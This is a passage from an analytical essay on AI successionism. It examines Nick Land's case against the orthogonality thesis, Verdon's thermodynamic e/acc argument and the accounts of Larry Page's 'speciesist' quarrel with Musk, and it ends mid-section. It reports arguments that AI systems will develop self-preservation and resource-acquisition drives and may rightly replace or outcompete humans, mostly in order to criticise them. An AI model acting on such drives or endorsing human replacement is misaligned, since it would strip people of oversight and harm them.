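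Land argued against the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a brilliant AI that wants only to make paperclips. As Müller and Cannon explain, the thesis is a premise in the argument that superintelligence threatens human existence, since without it one might hope that a very intelligent machine would also be wise. If Land is right, a superintelligence would lose interest in paperclips, which removes one of safety advocates' fears, but it would also lose interest in humans, which defeats their main hope.

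Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to develop certain drives. Land's argument starts from this claim, which his opponents also accept. He lists the drives as self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. An AI needs these whether its goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, so most people call them instrumental.

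Land thinks the only real purposes are Omohundro drives, which are subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that help achieve almost any goal. In "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land says that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence is that everything living creatures value for its own sake began as a means to something else and then outgrew that role. Parents love their children for their own sake, for example, but the love evolved because it helped genes to spread.

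Land then argues from competition. Intelligence helps with every goal, so an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will keep gaining on rivals that divert effort to other ends. Over time, only minds that pursue their own improvement will remain. Land's answer to the objection that humanity would then be doomed is that a frightening conclusion may still be true.

In "Will-to-Think", Land turned from what will happen to what we should choose. Critics of his view liked to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he is against killing now, and the critics argued that a superintelligence would protect its goals in the same way. Land instead imagined a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values, in ways he could not foresee without taking it. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above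 intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks anyone who answers yes undermines their own position, because they have to use their intelligence to defend it.

### What each side takes for granted

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides address different questions. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* presents the thesis as a claim that at least one possible agent combines great intelligence with a given goal, not that every design allows this. Land is mostly asking which agents would win. Even if every paperclip-maker lost to a self-improver, paperclip-makers would still be possible, and one might do a lot of damage before it lost.

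It is also unclear that the paperclip-maker would lose. A more intelligent machine can make more paperclips, so it too has a reason to improve itself. It could spend a thousand years on nothing but its own improvement and start production after its rivals were gone. During the contest it would behave just like the mind Land describes, and its goal would not put it at a disadvantage. According to Arbital, the thesis fails only if the paperclip-maker has a defect in self-understanding that both keeps it from noticing that paperclips are pointless and makes it less intelligent. Land assumes something like this. He says that a mind able to examine itself will recognize that an arbitrary goal is pointless, but he does not show what makes a goal arbitrary to the mind that has it.

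If anything, Land's evidence from evolution counts against his argument. Even if all our values began as means to reproduction, people now value music, friendship and truth for themselves, and many use contraception. They understand quite well where their values came from and keep them anyway. Omohundro also claims less than Land needs. In his own summary, he describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

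Land's argument also assumes that competition will continue. If one AI or one government became strong enough to stop all rivals, nothing would force it to keep sacrificing its other goals for speed. Land would reply that no such power could last. Sutton's argument also depends on the claim that nobody will ever be able to impose a halt, and neither man has done much to prove it.

The choice in "Will-to-Think" is too stark. Gandhi could ask for a smaller dose, study ethics for ten years first, or look for a pill with fewer side effects. A mother could think very carefully about a drug that might stop her loving her child and still refuse it, so refusing the drug is not the same as refusing to think. People can trust intelligence to find out what is true without wanting it more than everything else.

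*The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, sets out several assumptions that defenders of orthogonality also make. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds that giving a goal to an intelligent mind is no harder than the goal itself. This suggests that a mind has separate parts for beliefs and values, so that its beliefs can grow while its values stay fixed. Taylor doubts that minds divide so neatly, because people express their values in terms of what they think exists, and learning changes what they think exists. For example, someone who wants above all to save souls may come to believe that there are none. He can look for the nearest thing in his new picture of the world, but more than one thing may qualify, and his old goal doesn't determine which he should choose.

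Taylor credits Land with inspiring many of these thoughts but does not accept that all intelligent minds end up wanting the same thing. The standard mathematical model of a rational agent does not fix the agent's preferences or its beliefs about questions that no evidence could settle, so two perfectly rational agents could differ forever. Taylor thinks growing intelligence changes values but does not make them converge.

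This middle position seems the most reasonable of the three. If it is right, safety advocates have reason to worry, because an AI trained to care about people might come to understand "people" or "care" in a way we would not recognize. But it does not support Land's prediction that intelligence will end up valuing only itself.

Pollack, a conservative blogger, says "Against Orthogonality" contains a statement of faith. Land claims that a search for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, and Pollack replies that Land can believe this but cannot know it. He adds that even if Land is right, people are then free to choose their own goals, including the happiness of human societies. In either case, Pollack sides with humans, whom he calls "the monkeys".

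### A name, and a quarrel on the left

Land had been writing texts like these for well over a decade before the view had a settled name. Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967) had called one faction, which wanted to share advanced technology with ordinary people, Accelerationists. The critic Benjamin Noys gave the word its philosophical sense in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), where he used it for the idea that, if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should push capitalism further, on the principle that worse is better. Alex Williams's e-flux essay *Escape Velocities* notes that Noys meant the word critically and applied it to French thinkers of the 1970s, including Deleuze and Guattari.

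Williams wanted to keep the acceleration but change its direction. In 2013 he and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto that called for faster technological progress against capitalism instead of through it. Williams argued in his essay that Land's vision made sense in the 1990s but makes less sense now, partly because Land dismisses politics as sentimental. This accelerationist reply is the closest to ordinary humanism because it leaves people to decide what the technology is for.

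In his 2017 essay, Land argues that a left-wing accelerationism is impossible because anything able to keep feeding acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". That is true only because he defines capital as whatever accelerates. By that definition, a laboratory that sped up science for fifty years would count as capital even if the public owned it.

Brassier, who helped to edit *Fanged Noumena*, argued at a conference in London in 2010 that if human agency is an illusion, as Land claims, no one can follow Land's advice to accelerate. He also argued that people who give up their own aims will end up serving someone who still has some, probably an ordinary capitalist rather than an intelligence from the future.

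Mark Fisher, a cultural critic who had belonged to the Warwick group, objected that Land had misread how capitalism works. He argued that capitalism depends on family, nation and familiar comforts to hold together the society it disrupts, so it cannot eventually discard them. If he is right, the process Land described cannot leave humans behind completely. His objection is strongest while firms need human workers and customers, and would be weaker if machines could replace both.

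### Reza Negarestani's inhumanism

The most developed philosophical reply to Land comes from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who once wrote in a similar style. In *Drafting the Inhuman* (2013), he described Land's view of capitalism as a process that delivers the human into "an unbound state of dissolution". In "The Labor of the Inhuman", published in two parts in 2014, he argued that the human being is unfinished and that completing it is up to us.

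Negarestani argues that someone who commits himself to a claim or a principle also takes on its consequences, most of which he has not yet seen. A man who declares that all people deserve equal respect may find, years later, that this condemns the way he runs his household. He must then change his conduct or revise the principle. Negarestani thinks that being human is also a commitment, to give reasons and answer for them, and that those who do so honestly will keep revising their idea of what a human being is. e-flux's *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* describes this as a "revisionary program of reason against the self-portrait of humanity".

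Future reasoners might have different bodies, or none, and might find our self-image odd. But Negarestani sets his inhumanism against antihumanism. In *The Labor of the Inhuman I* (2014), he calls humanity as it has developed historically an "indispensable runway" for this change. In his account, people make the change themselves, for reasons they can defend to one another, whereas in Land's texts it happens to them. Guariento (2017) thinks that Land's project reached a dead end and that Negarestani's idea of human nature as upgradable is its only possible continuation.

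In December 2025 Negarestani returned to the subject in a talk, which Triple Ampersand published as *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He promised not to be polite, saying that politeness becomes a form of complicity when a position "immunizes itself against reasons". That charge fits the passages where Land stops arguing and asks who is going to win. It fits "Will-to-Think" less well, since that post claims to put thinking above everything. But the post uses "thinking" to mean whatever makes a mind more powerful, whereas Negarestani means a practice in which a weaker party can be right.

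Negarestani shows that a victory by machines would not establish who deserved to win, so Land's forecast of one is not a reason to welcome it. He does not refute the forecast itself, because a society of excellent reasoners could still lose a war to machines that never give reasons.

### No promise to people

Land shares the techno-optimist's confidence that technology will advance, but he does not promise that it will improve human life. In "Hell-Baked", another of his blog posts, he calls his outlook Social Darwinist and argues that everything of value came from merciless selection, in which most living things failed and died. He concludes that any escape from this process leads to decline. He says that his view offers the world "Eternal Hell" if all goes well.

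Many of Land's admirers are far more cheerful than he is. The investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, and e/acc took a good deal from him. Vincent Lê, who wrote a book on Land, argues in an essay reposted as QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026) that terrorists and "tech bros" alike treat accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon, while Land saw something much darker. In Land's theory, no person wields accelerationism for their own ends.

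Land also differs from Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to carry consciousness onward. In his posts, Land calls for intelligence, which he defines as the ability to create pockets of order in a universe that tends toward disorder. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense without being conscious. Land fits L Rudolf L's strong control successionism, but not the experiential kind, because he wants nothing to hold intelligence back.

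### Anti-humanism and reactionary politics

Land is now best known for the "Dark Enlightenment", which Sobchak describes as a movement of online right-wingers skeptical of liberal democracy. His anti-humanism is about twenty years older, and its politics were very different at first. According to Mackay and Brassier's introduction, his early essays attacked nationalism, racism and patriarchy as the restraints that kept capitalism from dissolving the old social order. In one of the first essays, from the late 1980s, he compared the modern system of nation states to apartheid and expected women to lead a violent revolution against it.

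After leaving Warwick, Land moved to Shanghai and reappeared in the 2010s as a far-right blogger. In March 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught, ended its relationship with him over tweets that it said expressed "intolerant opinions about Muslims and immigrants", according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Land*. He also quarrelled with others on the right. He divided its online reactionaries into religious traditionalists, ethnic nationalists and "techno-commercialists", placed himself among the last, and once wrote that techno-commercialists were not really reactionaries.

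The theorist McKenzie Wark, in Verso's *On Nick Land*, does not read Land's later positions as though they "were always present in embryo". That seems logically right, since someone could accept the whole theory of the loop and be a communist, and many reactionaries believe in the special dignity of human beings. The two periods are still connected, because Land never had much reason to defend democratic politics. He saw it as a brake on capital in the 1990s and as a cause of decay in the 2010s. His views on immigrants should not count as evidence against his views on AI, but a reader may fairly notice that both show contempt for human weakness.

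Interest in Land revived in 2025. Spike (2025) lists long articles about him in *Compact* and the *Financial Times*, and expresses surprise that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson had discussed the Warwick group. In February 2026, Land visited San Francisco and first met Curtis Yarvin, the blogger who founded neoreaction. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes the party in Land's honor, where the musician Grimes crossed a crowded room to meet him.

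He also recorded a long conversation with Lê, in which they discussed politics as a "friendly AI project". The term normally means an attempt to build an AI that keeps to human values, and it suits Land's theory, in which politics is an attempt to keep capital serving people. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê says he tends to dismiss the question of how a thinker in Kant's critical tradition "actually" feels about his subject, because feelings are not the point. "Totally," Land replies. Yet in an old blog post, Land described an AI that breaks free and turns the solar system into computing machinery, then asked whether "the cosmic case for human extinction" had ever been more lucidly presented. Unlike a forecast, which can be made without feelings, a case for extinction takes a side.

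## What Guillaume Verdon wrote about replacing humans, and how he later explained it

Guillaume Verdon adopted Nick Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence but presented it as good news. Verdon is a theoretical physicist who has worked on black holes and quantum computing. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he led quantum deep learning research at Google X, the company's laboratory for ambitious projects. He then founded Extropic, a start-up designing computing hardware for AI. In 2022 he helped start e/acc under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder.

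Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos in December 2023. Its reporters matched details that Jezos had let slip about himself with public facts about Verdon, and a forensic expert compared recordings of the two voices. The expert estimated that Jezos's voice was nearly three million times more likely to be Verdon's than anyone else's. Verdon confirmed the story, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* prints the photo he posted under his real name the next day. Verdon therefore wrote what was published as Jezos, but other people have also published under the e/acc label, and critics often attribute their words to him.

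### What he wrote in 2022

The fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points dated July 10, 2022. Verdon wrote it as Jezos with a co-author, bayeslord, which is also a pseudonym. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) described the points as quickly put together and referred readers to an "original post" by somebody called Swarthy, so Verdon was not the first to write about e/acc.

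In *Notes*, the two contrast e/acc with transhumanism and say that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of minds and living things. They add that "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists", because spreading to the stars would require the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to be "transduced", or converted, to non-biological substrates. This passage mentions Beff by name, so it is the best evidence of what Verdon himself believed in 2022. The words "parts of" imply that other members might disagree.

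Verdon's reason has some force. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light-years away, and a probe as fast as Voyager 1 would need roughly 75,000 years to get there. A machine that can shut down for the trip would cope better than people, who need food and air. But sending machines to the stars doesn't require replacing the people on Earth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an optimistic future in which AIs and cyborgs colonize the galaxy while most humans stay behind and either live on or die out on Earth. Verdon's point about the stars is compatible with both outcomes.

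The remark about the substrate is also compatible with keeping human minds, if an upload can still be the same person. One reader, commenting on Verdon's critics, said he would be happy to live as an upload. He is a posthumanist by Verdon's definition, though many people would call him a transhumanist. Some of the anger at Verdon may come from this difference in terms.

Elsewhere in *Notes*, the two went further and argued that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". They called an exclusive focus on transhumanism "awfully anthropocentric" and predicted that people would come to see it as we now see geocentrism, the belief that everything revolves around the Earth. The comparison is weak. Geocentrism was a mistake about how the planets move, and astronomers refuted it by observation. A parent who cares more about her children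 than about the total amount of intelligence is expressing a value, which observation can't refute.

They also argued that if every species among our ancestors had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself", we would never have existed. The older branch can survive a fork, as chimpanzees have, but every other human species is gone, and *Homo erectus* would have had good reason to be scared if it could have known. We are glad it happened because we are the ones who came after. Accepting the argument means judging our own replacement from the successor's side, and the argument gives no reason why we should.

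The two did not call for people to die in any of these points. When they attacked the wish to preserve humanity "in our current state", they were objecting to keeping humanity unchanged, not to its survival. Their view fits L Rudolf L's experiential successionism fairly well, since they cared that the light of consciousness should go on and not about what carried it. They did not discuss what should happen to people alive now.

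### A harsher line without a known author

Critics often quote a much colder sentence: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Business Insider took it from what it called a "jargon-filled website" promoting e/acc. The Business Insider passage, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces, attributes the sentence only to "the site" and names no author.

Just before the line about affinity, the website's author professed "faith in the adaptation process" and a wish to speed it up to its limit, "the technocapital singularity". *Notes* has a point that expresses the same faith and names the same limit, so whoever wrote for the website had probably read it closely. The writer could be Verdon, bayeslord or an admirer summarizing them, and the resemblance isn't enough to determine which. Without better evidence, the line can be attributed only to an e/acc website, not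 to Verdon.

Having no affinity for humans goes further than having no allegiance to biology, because a person with no allegiance to biology may still be very fond of people. The website's line also mentions the "human mind structure," which an uploaded person would still have after leaving the body behind. Someone who believed the line would have no more attachment to the upload than to the body.

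### From physics to a duty

Unlike most successionists, Verdon claims that physics supports his view. He starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed in the 2010s that matter under a steady supply of energy can organize itself in lifelike ways. England called this dissipative adaptation.

The idea rests on a result about heat. Suppose that a group of molecules changes from one arrangement to another and gives off an amount of heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T*. The Crooks relation compares the probability of that path with the probability of the same path run backward:

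P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why a dropped ball comes to rest and slightly warms the floor, and why a warm floor never throws a ball into the air.

England applied this to matter driven by an outside source of energy, such as molecules in sunlight. A clump of molecules needs energy to get over the barrier between one shape and another. It can get that energy from the light if its current shape happens to absorb it, and if it then loses the energy as heat, it is very unlikely to change back. After many such changes, the matter may have settled into shapes that are unusually good at absorbing and releasing energy from that particular source, and that might look designed for it.

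*Notes* turns this into a much larger claim, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder). It explains replication, evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this tendency, and concludes that one goal of e/acc is to help the process accelerate.

The writer Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dismisses the physics as a way to impress technologists by sounding scientific "even if it's nonsense". She singles out the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three related but separate results. "Nonsense" is too harsh for the starting point, since the Crooks relation is sound and England's proposal is serious physics. Living things also do produce a lot of entropy. Barandiaran, a philosopher at the University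 of the Basque Country, attributes this to life's growing complexity rather than its breakdown. He also notes that people who bring thermodynamics into discussions of the ecological crisis often sound fatalistic.

The Crooks relation supports much less than *Notes* requires. It compares a path with its own reverse, not with a path to a different future. Which of two futures matter ends up in also depends on how much energy each arrangement stores and how high the barriers are on the way. At ordinary pressure, for example, thermodynamics favors graphite over diamond, but the diamonds in rings don't turn into graphite because the barrier is too high. England also showed that anything that copies itself must give off at least a certain amount of heat. But this is only a minimum, and when food is scarce, a bacterium that uses energy efficiently may well outgrow a wasteful one.

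Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* agrees with much of the outlook but suggests that we will probably need new physics, "perhaps very different from today's", to understand how life and consciousness emerge.

Even if the physics were all correct, a description of where matter tends to go wouldn't settle whether we should help it get there. A reader made this point under the original post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer. He explains that her death is the "will of the universe" and that her nitrogen and phosphorus will be useful to younger living things. The doctor is right about the chemistry but gives no reason why it should matter more than the patient.

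Verdon needs a premise about value to get from the tendency to a duty. One possible premise is that whatever the universe favors is good, but hardly anyone would accept that on reflection, since it would make a forest fire better than a forest. Another is that life and intelligence are good and that more would be better. Many people could accept that, but the duty would then depend entirely on the value of life and intelligence, and the physics would only help explain how to get more of them.

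*Notes* moves from one to the other by changing a word. Its early points describe matter converting free energy to entropy, but when it reaches the "will of the universe", it describes civilizations converting free energy to "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity that can be calculated for a cup of tea, whereas utility means usefulness to someone, and the dispute is about whose utility should count.

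The argument also has the same difficulty as Sutton's call to resist central control. If regulators could slow the process down, as Verdon fears, then people have some choice about the future, and we can ask which future we want.

### The Sun, a person and a kettle

Someone who wants to obey the thermodynamic tendency also has to decide how to measure it, and different measures give very different rankings.

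The simplest measure is total power. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about twenty trillion times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that all of humanity uses. By this measure, civilization adds almost nothing, and the best thing that could happen in our part of the universe happened when the Sun began to shine.

That can't be what Verdon has in mind, and an obvious repair is to divide by mass:

| | Power (watts) | Mass (kilograms) | Watts per kilogram |
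|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.0002 |
| A resting adult | 100 | 70 | 1.4 |
| An AI chip with its board and heat sink | 700 | 2 | 350 |
| An electric kettle | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

The figures are round, and the two kilograms for the chip are a generous guess, but large errors wouldn't change the order. Per kilogram, a person releases about 7,000 times as much power as the Sun, and the chip releases about 250 times as much as the person. This order resembles the story in *Notes*, in which stars lead to life and life leads to machines, but the kettle ranks above all three.

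Verdon could answer that a kettle doesn't capture any energy for itself because people plug it in, but the same is true of the chip. He could count the whole system of power stations, factories and people that keeps the chip running, but most of that system's mass is concrete and steel, so the chip's lead would shrink or disappear. Or he could count only the energy that intelligent beings use for their own purposes. This is the most sensible measure, but choosing it requires first deciding that intelligence is what matters.

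Entropy doesn't support the argument either. The Moon, which has no life, absorbs nearly nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches it and turns it into heat, while the Earth absorbs only about seven-tenths. In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant allows that life might maximize entropy production on a planet, because the Earth can't easily become anything worse. But Verdon applies the principle to the whole universe, where black holes increase entropy far more than life does. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has about ten billion billion times the Sun's entropy. The participant says that a morality requiring us to make black holes would be a dumb one.

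So the measure has to come from somewhere else, such as a belief about consciousness, knowledge or happiness. People can have good reasons for such beliefs, and Verdon may too, but he can't derive the beliefs from measurements of energy use.

### Competition without a driver

Verdon also argues against government control. *Notes* describes companies, states and other groups as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as the intelligence that moves resources to the groups most useful to civilization. According to *Notes*, governments that try to control this chaotic system with models simple enough for humans to understand are bound to fail, and it is better to keep variety high and let the system adapt.

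Part of this is a familiar and reasonable case for markets, since central planners do know too little and silence the people who could correct them. But people can still improve a system they can't predict. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover.

The argument about models also has greater implications for people than *Notes* admits. If decisions that humans can understand are a bottleneck, removing the bottleneck means removing humans from the decisions. Rudolf's control successionist wants AI to be in control, whereas Verdon would rather nobody were, but the result might feel much the same to most people.

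Verdon and his co-author cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to show that variety helps. In their version, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population multiplies by 1.2 each generation and the other half by 0.8. The average is 1.0 and the variance is 0.04. After one generation, the first group makes up 60 percent of the population and the average has risen to 1.04, an increase equal to the variance. Neither group has improved. The average rose because the weaker group shrank, and after ten generations that group makes up less than 2 percent of the population.

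If AI systems and humans compete for the same resources, humans could easily lose. *Notes* gives reason to think so, because it predicts that selection will favor "higher forms of intelligence". Working with machines might protect people for a while, but Astral Codex Ten cites chess as a discouraging precedent. For about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

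Verdon and bayeslord offered the reassurance that the winners will be conscious. They dismissed the fear of "zombie" intelligence, a clever system with no inner life, because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". They gave no evidence for this. They might be right, since consciousness presumably evolved because it was useful or came along with something useful. But Alexander points out that consciousness may belong to only a few of the many ways of processing information, and that today's AI has nothing like the brain waves that seem to go with it in humans. If the first superintelligent systems are zombies and they outcompete us, acceleration will have failed by Verdon's own standards, because it will have ended the consciousness he wanted to spread to the stars.

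### How he later explained himself

After Forbes named him, Verdon described his purpose in gentler terms. He wrote that he had started the account "to spread hope, optimism, and a will to build the future", and that civilization needed new ideas and new kinds of computer to reach "grander scope & scale and a prosperous future". His goal was still the growth of civilization, and he still believed that thermodynamics and AI held many of the answers. He did not mention the post-humanism of 2022 or withdraw it.

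By then Verdon had a new audience, because he was presenting Extropic in public. The company raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church. Verdon said that ideas from his work on computing had influenced the first e/acc writings. White suspects that e/acc, like other Silicon Valley philosophies, mostly helps its followers justify getting rich. It is fair to read Verdon's later statements with care, since few investors want to hear that humans could be replaced. But having a reason to avoid the subject does not show what he privately thinks, and he may always have cared more about growth than about whether intelligence is biological or artificial.

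The investor Joe Lonsdale introduced Verdon to podcast listeners as the man who began e/acc as "a cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". By that description, e/acc is mostly an attitude, and people who like nuclear power and dislike bureaucracy can join without any opinion about posthumans. But The Independent reports that Verdon also regards e/acc as a "meta-religion", and that critics object to his "stated comfort" with the possibility that machines will replace biological humans. The same article describes a rave in November 2023, which Extropic co-sponsored, where supporters danced under banners that read "ACCELERATE OR DIE".

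People disagree about how comfortable Verdon is with AI replacing humans. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself expects would probably kill everyone, and that Verdon thinks this would be good. One reader objected that much of the post was about what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety advocate, thinks Verdon believes. Another passed on a defense from a friend, who reported that Verdon had said he did not expect AI to murder everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value than one with more.

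That account is secondhand, and its argument is incomplete, because terrible things happen all the time even though the world would be better without them. The friend supplied the missing step by arguing that markets steer AI away from killing people because doing so would be an enormous economic loss. That protects people only while the economy depends on them, and Andrew Critch fears that it may stop depending on them.

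The defense does at least separate the belief that AI won't kill us from the belief that it wouldn't matter if it did, which critics tend to merge. Only the second belief gives up on humans. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* says that accelerationists believe the existential risks of AI to be very low or nonexistent, and presents Verdon as one of their leading thinkers. If the friend's report is accurate, Verdon holds the first belief and would also count human extinction as a loss if it left less consciousness in the world.

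This leaves out the case in which the machines are conscious and more numerous than humans ever were. The friend's own example was an asteroid that kills every human while AI survives. He said that, from the e/acc point of view, it would be good that some highly conscious life was left. Most humanists could agree with that, much as a dying woman may be glad that her students will carry on her work. They would disagree with Verdon if he thought the asteroid had done no harm.

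## What Larry Page is reported to have said

Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin, owes his reputation as a successionist mainly to a quarrel with Elon Musk. Unlike Richard Sutton, Nick Land and Guillaume Verdon, Page has not set out his views in public talks or texts, and the evidence about him consists mostly of what Musk, one bystander and several writers say he said. His opinion matters because he was running Google when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) guessed that if superintelligent digital life takes over the universe in his lifetime, it will be because of Page's decisions.

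Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. In an extract from his biography of Musk, published in TIME, Walter Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night conversations. They probably had versions of this argument many times, which may explain why accounts of it differ.

### Five accounts

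Tegmark told the story first, and he was there when it happened. He dates it to July 18, 2015, at a party in Napa Valley given by Musk and Talulah Riley, his wife at the time. Tegmark and Page had dinner together with their wives. After cocktails, Page and Musk began a debate that lasted into the small hours, while a growing circle of guests listened. As Tegmark summarizes it, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. If people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome would almost certainly be good. Page thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form, which was also Verdon's reason for wanting to leave biology behind. His main worries were that "AI paranoia" would delay all this or bring about a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why he was so confident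 that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist", for treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon. (Whether that is a fair complaint is a philosophical question.)

Musk told his own version on Fox News in April 2023. According to Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*, he said that Page wanted "basically a digital god" as soon as possible, and that Page called him a speciesist when he asked how they would make sure humanity was okay. Musk added that "there were witnesses" but didn't name any.

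Isaacson's biography, published that September, places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In its account, Musk warns that AI might make humans irrelevant or even extinct, and Page asks why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness. Musk answers that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light. In a longer extract, Readly's *The control key* (2023), Page considers this "sentimental nonsense" and asks why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable. Page's view is much the same as Daniel Faggella's idea of the flame.

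*The New York Times* reconstructed the quarrel in December 2023, and Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023) summarizes its account. According to the Times, Page and Musk argued in 2015 during a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday at a Napa Valley resort. Page described a "digital utopia" in which humans eventually merge with intelligent machines and various forms of intelligence compete.

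Musk gave the most recent account under oath on April 28, 2026, in a federal court in Oakland, California. He was suing OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes this testimony most fully.

| Account | Date given for the argument | Was the teller present? | What Page is supposed to have said | The teller's interest |
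|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | July 18, 2015 | Yes, as a bystander | Digital life is the "natural and desirable next step"; Musk is "specieist" | Campaigns for AI safety; Musk funded the cause |
| Musk on Fox News, April 2023 | None | Yes, as Page's opponent | Musk is a "speciesist" | Had fallen out with Page; was announcing an AI to rival ChatGPT |
| Isaacson's biography, September 2023 | 2013 | No | Machines that surpass us would be "the next stage of evolution"; Musk is a "specist" | Relied on Musk as a source |
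| *The New York Times*, December 2023 | 2015 | No | Humans will merge with machines; Musk is a "specieist" | No known stake in the quarrel |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | 2015 | Yes, as Page's opponent | Human extinction would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives"; Musk is a "speciesist" | Was suing OpenAI for $150 billion while running a competitor |

### Two known witnesses

All five accounts include some form of the word "speciesist", and most of them have Page describing digital life as the next step in evolution or as part of a utopia. Only two of the tellers, Tegmark and Musk, heard Page themselves, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the accounts came from five people who had each heard him.

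Isaacson got much of his version from Musk. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk told Isaacson how he and Page had come to disagree over AI. Isaacson may also have talked to other guests, but the scene favors Musk, who gets the last word: "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

The *Times* probably had at least one source besides Tegmark, possibly a new witness, because it reports details missing from his account of the evening: the merger of humans and machines, the competition between forms of intelligence and the three-day birthday celebration. The insult and the phrase "digital utopia" could have come from his book, which contains both. Business Insider mentions that several guests heard the argument, but does not identify the *Times*'s sources.

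The spelling of the insult is a small clue about who copied whom. A writer who has only heard the word will probably use the dictionary form, "speciesist". Tegmark wrote "specieist", as did Business Insider in its summary of the *Times*. Isaacson wrote "specist". According to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's complaint against OpenAI also used "specist" and included the "pro-human" reply. Two writers can make the same spelling mistake independently, but because the reply matches too, Musk's lawyers probably took the passage from Isaacson's biography, even though Musk himself had been in the argument.

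Musk may also have borrowed from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Penguin Random House's page for the book reproduces his endorsement of it as "a compelling guide", so he had probably read Tegmark's account before he told the story on television. His memory could still be accurate, since he was one of the two people arguing, but his later agreement with Tegmark is weaker corroboration than it would be if he had never seen the book.

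Tegmark is the better witness of the two, though not a neutral one. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which promotes research on AI safety. After the institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Musk gave $10 million for such research, according to IEEE Spectrum. Tegmark therefore had ties to Musk and shared his side of the argument. But he describes Page with affection, as thoughtful, soft-spoken and nothing like the pompous billionaires he had imagined as a child. He calls Page's defense of his position passionate and eloquent, and remarks that Page seemed outnumbered, so he probably wasn't trying to make Page look like a villain. He also published six years before Musk's Fox interview and seven years before the lawsuit, so he can't have shaped his account to help with either.

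Even Tegmark quotes very few of Page's words. The phrase "natural and desirable next step" is Tegmark's summary of a position he had named himself, and "specieist" is the only word in his account of the debate that he presents as Page's. Later writers have tended not to separate Tegmark's words from Page's. Slashdot's excerpt from an essay by David Price puts the phrase in quotation marks as Page's argument and adds that Page wanted to "let the best minds win", which is not in Tegmark's account of the party.

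### 2013 or 2015

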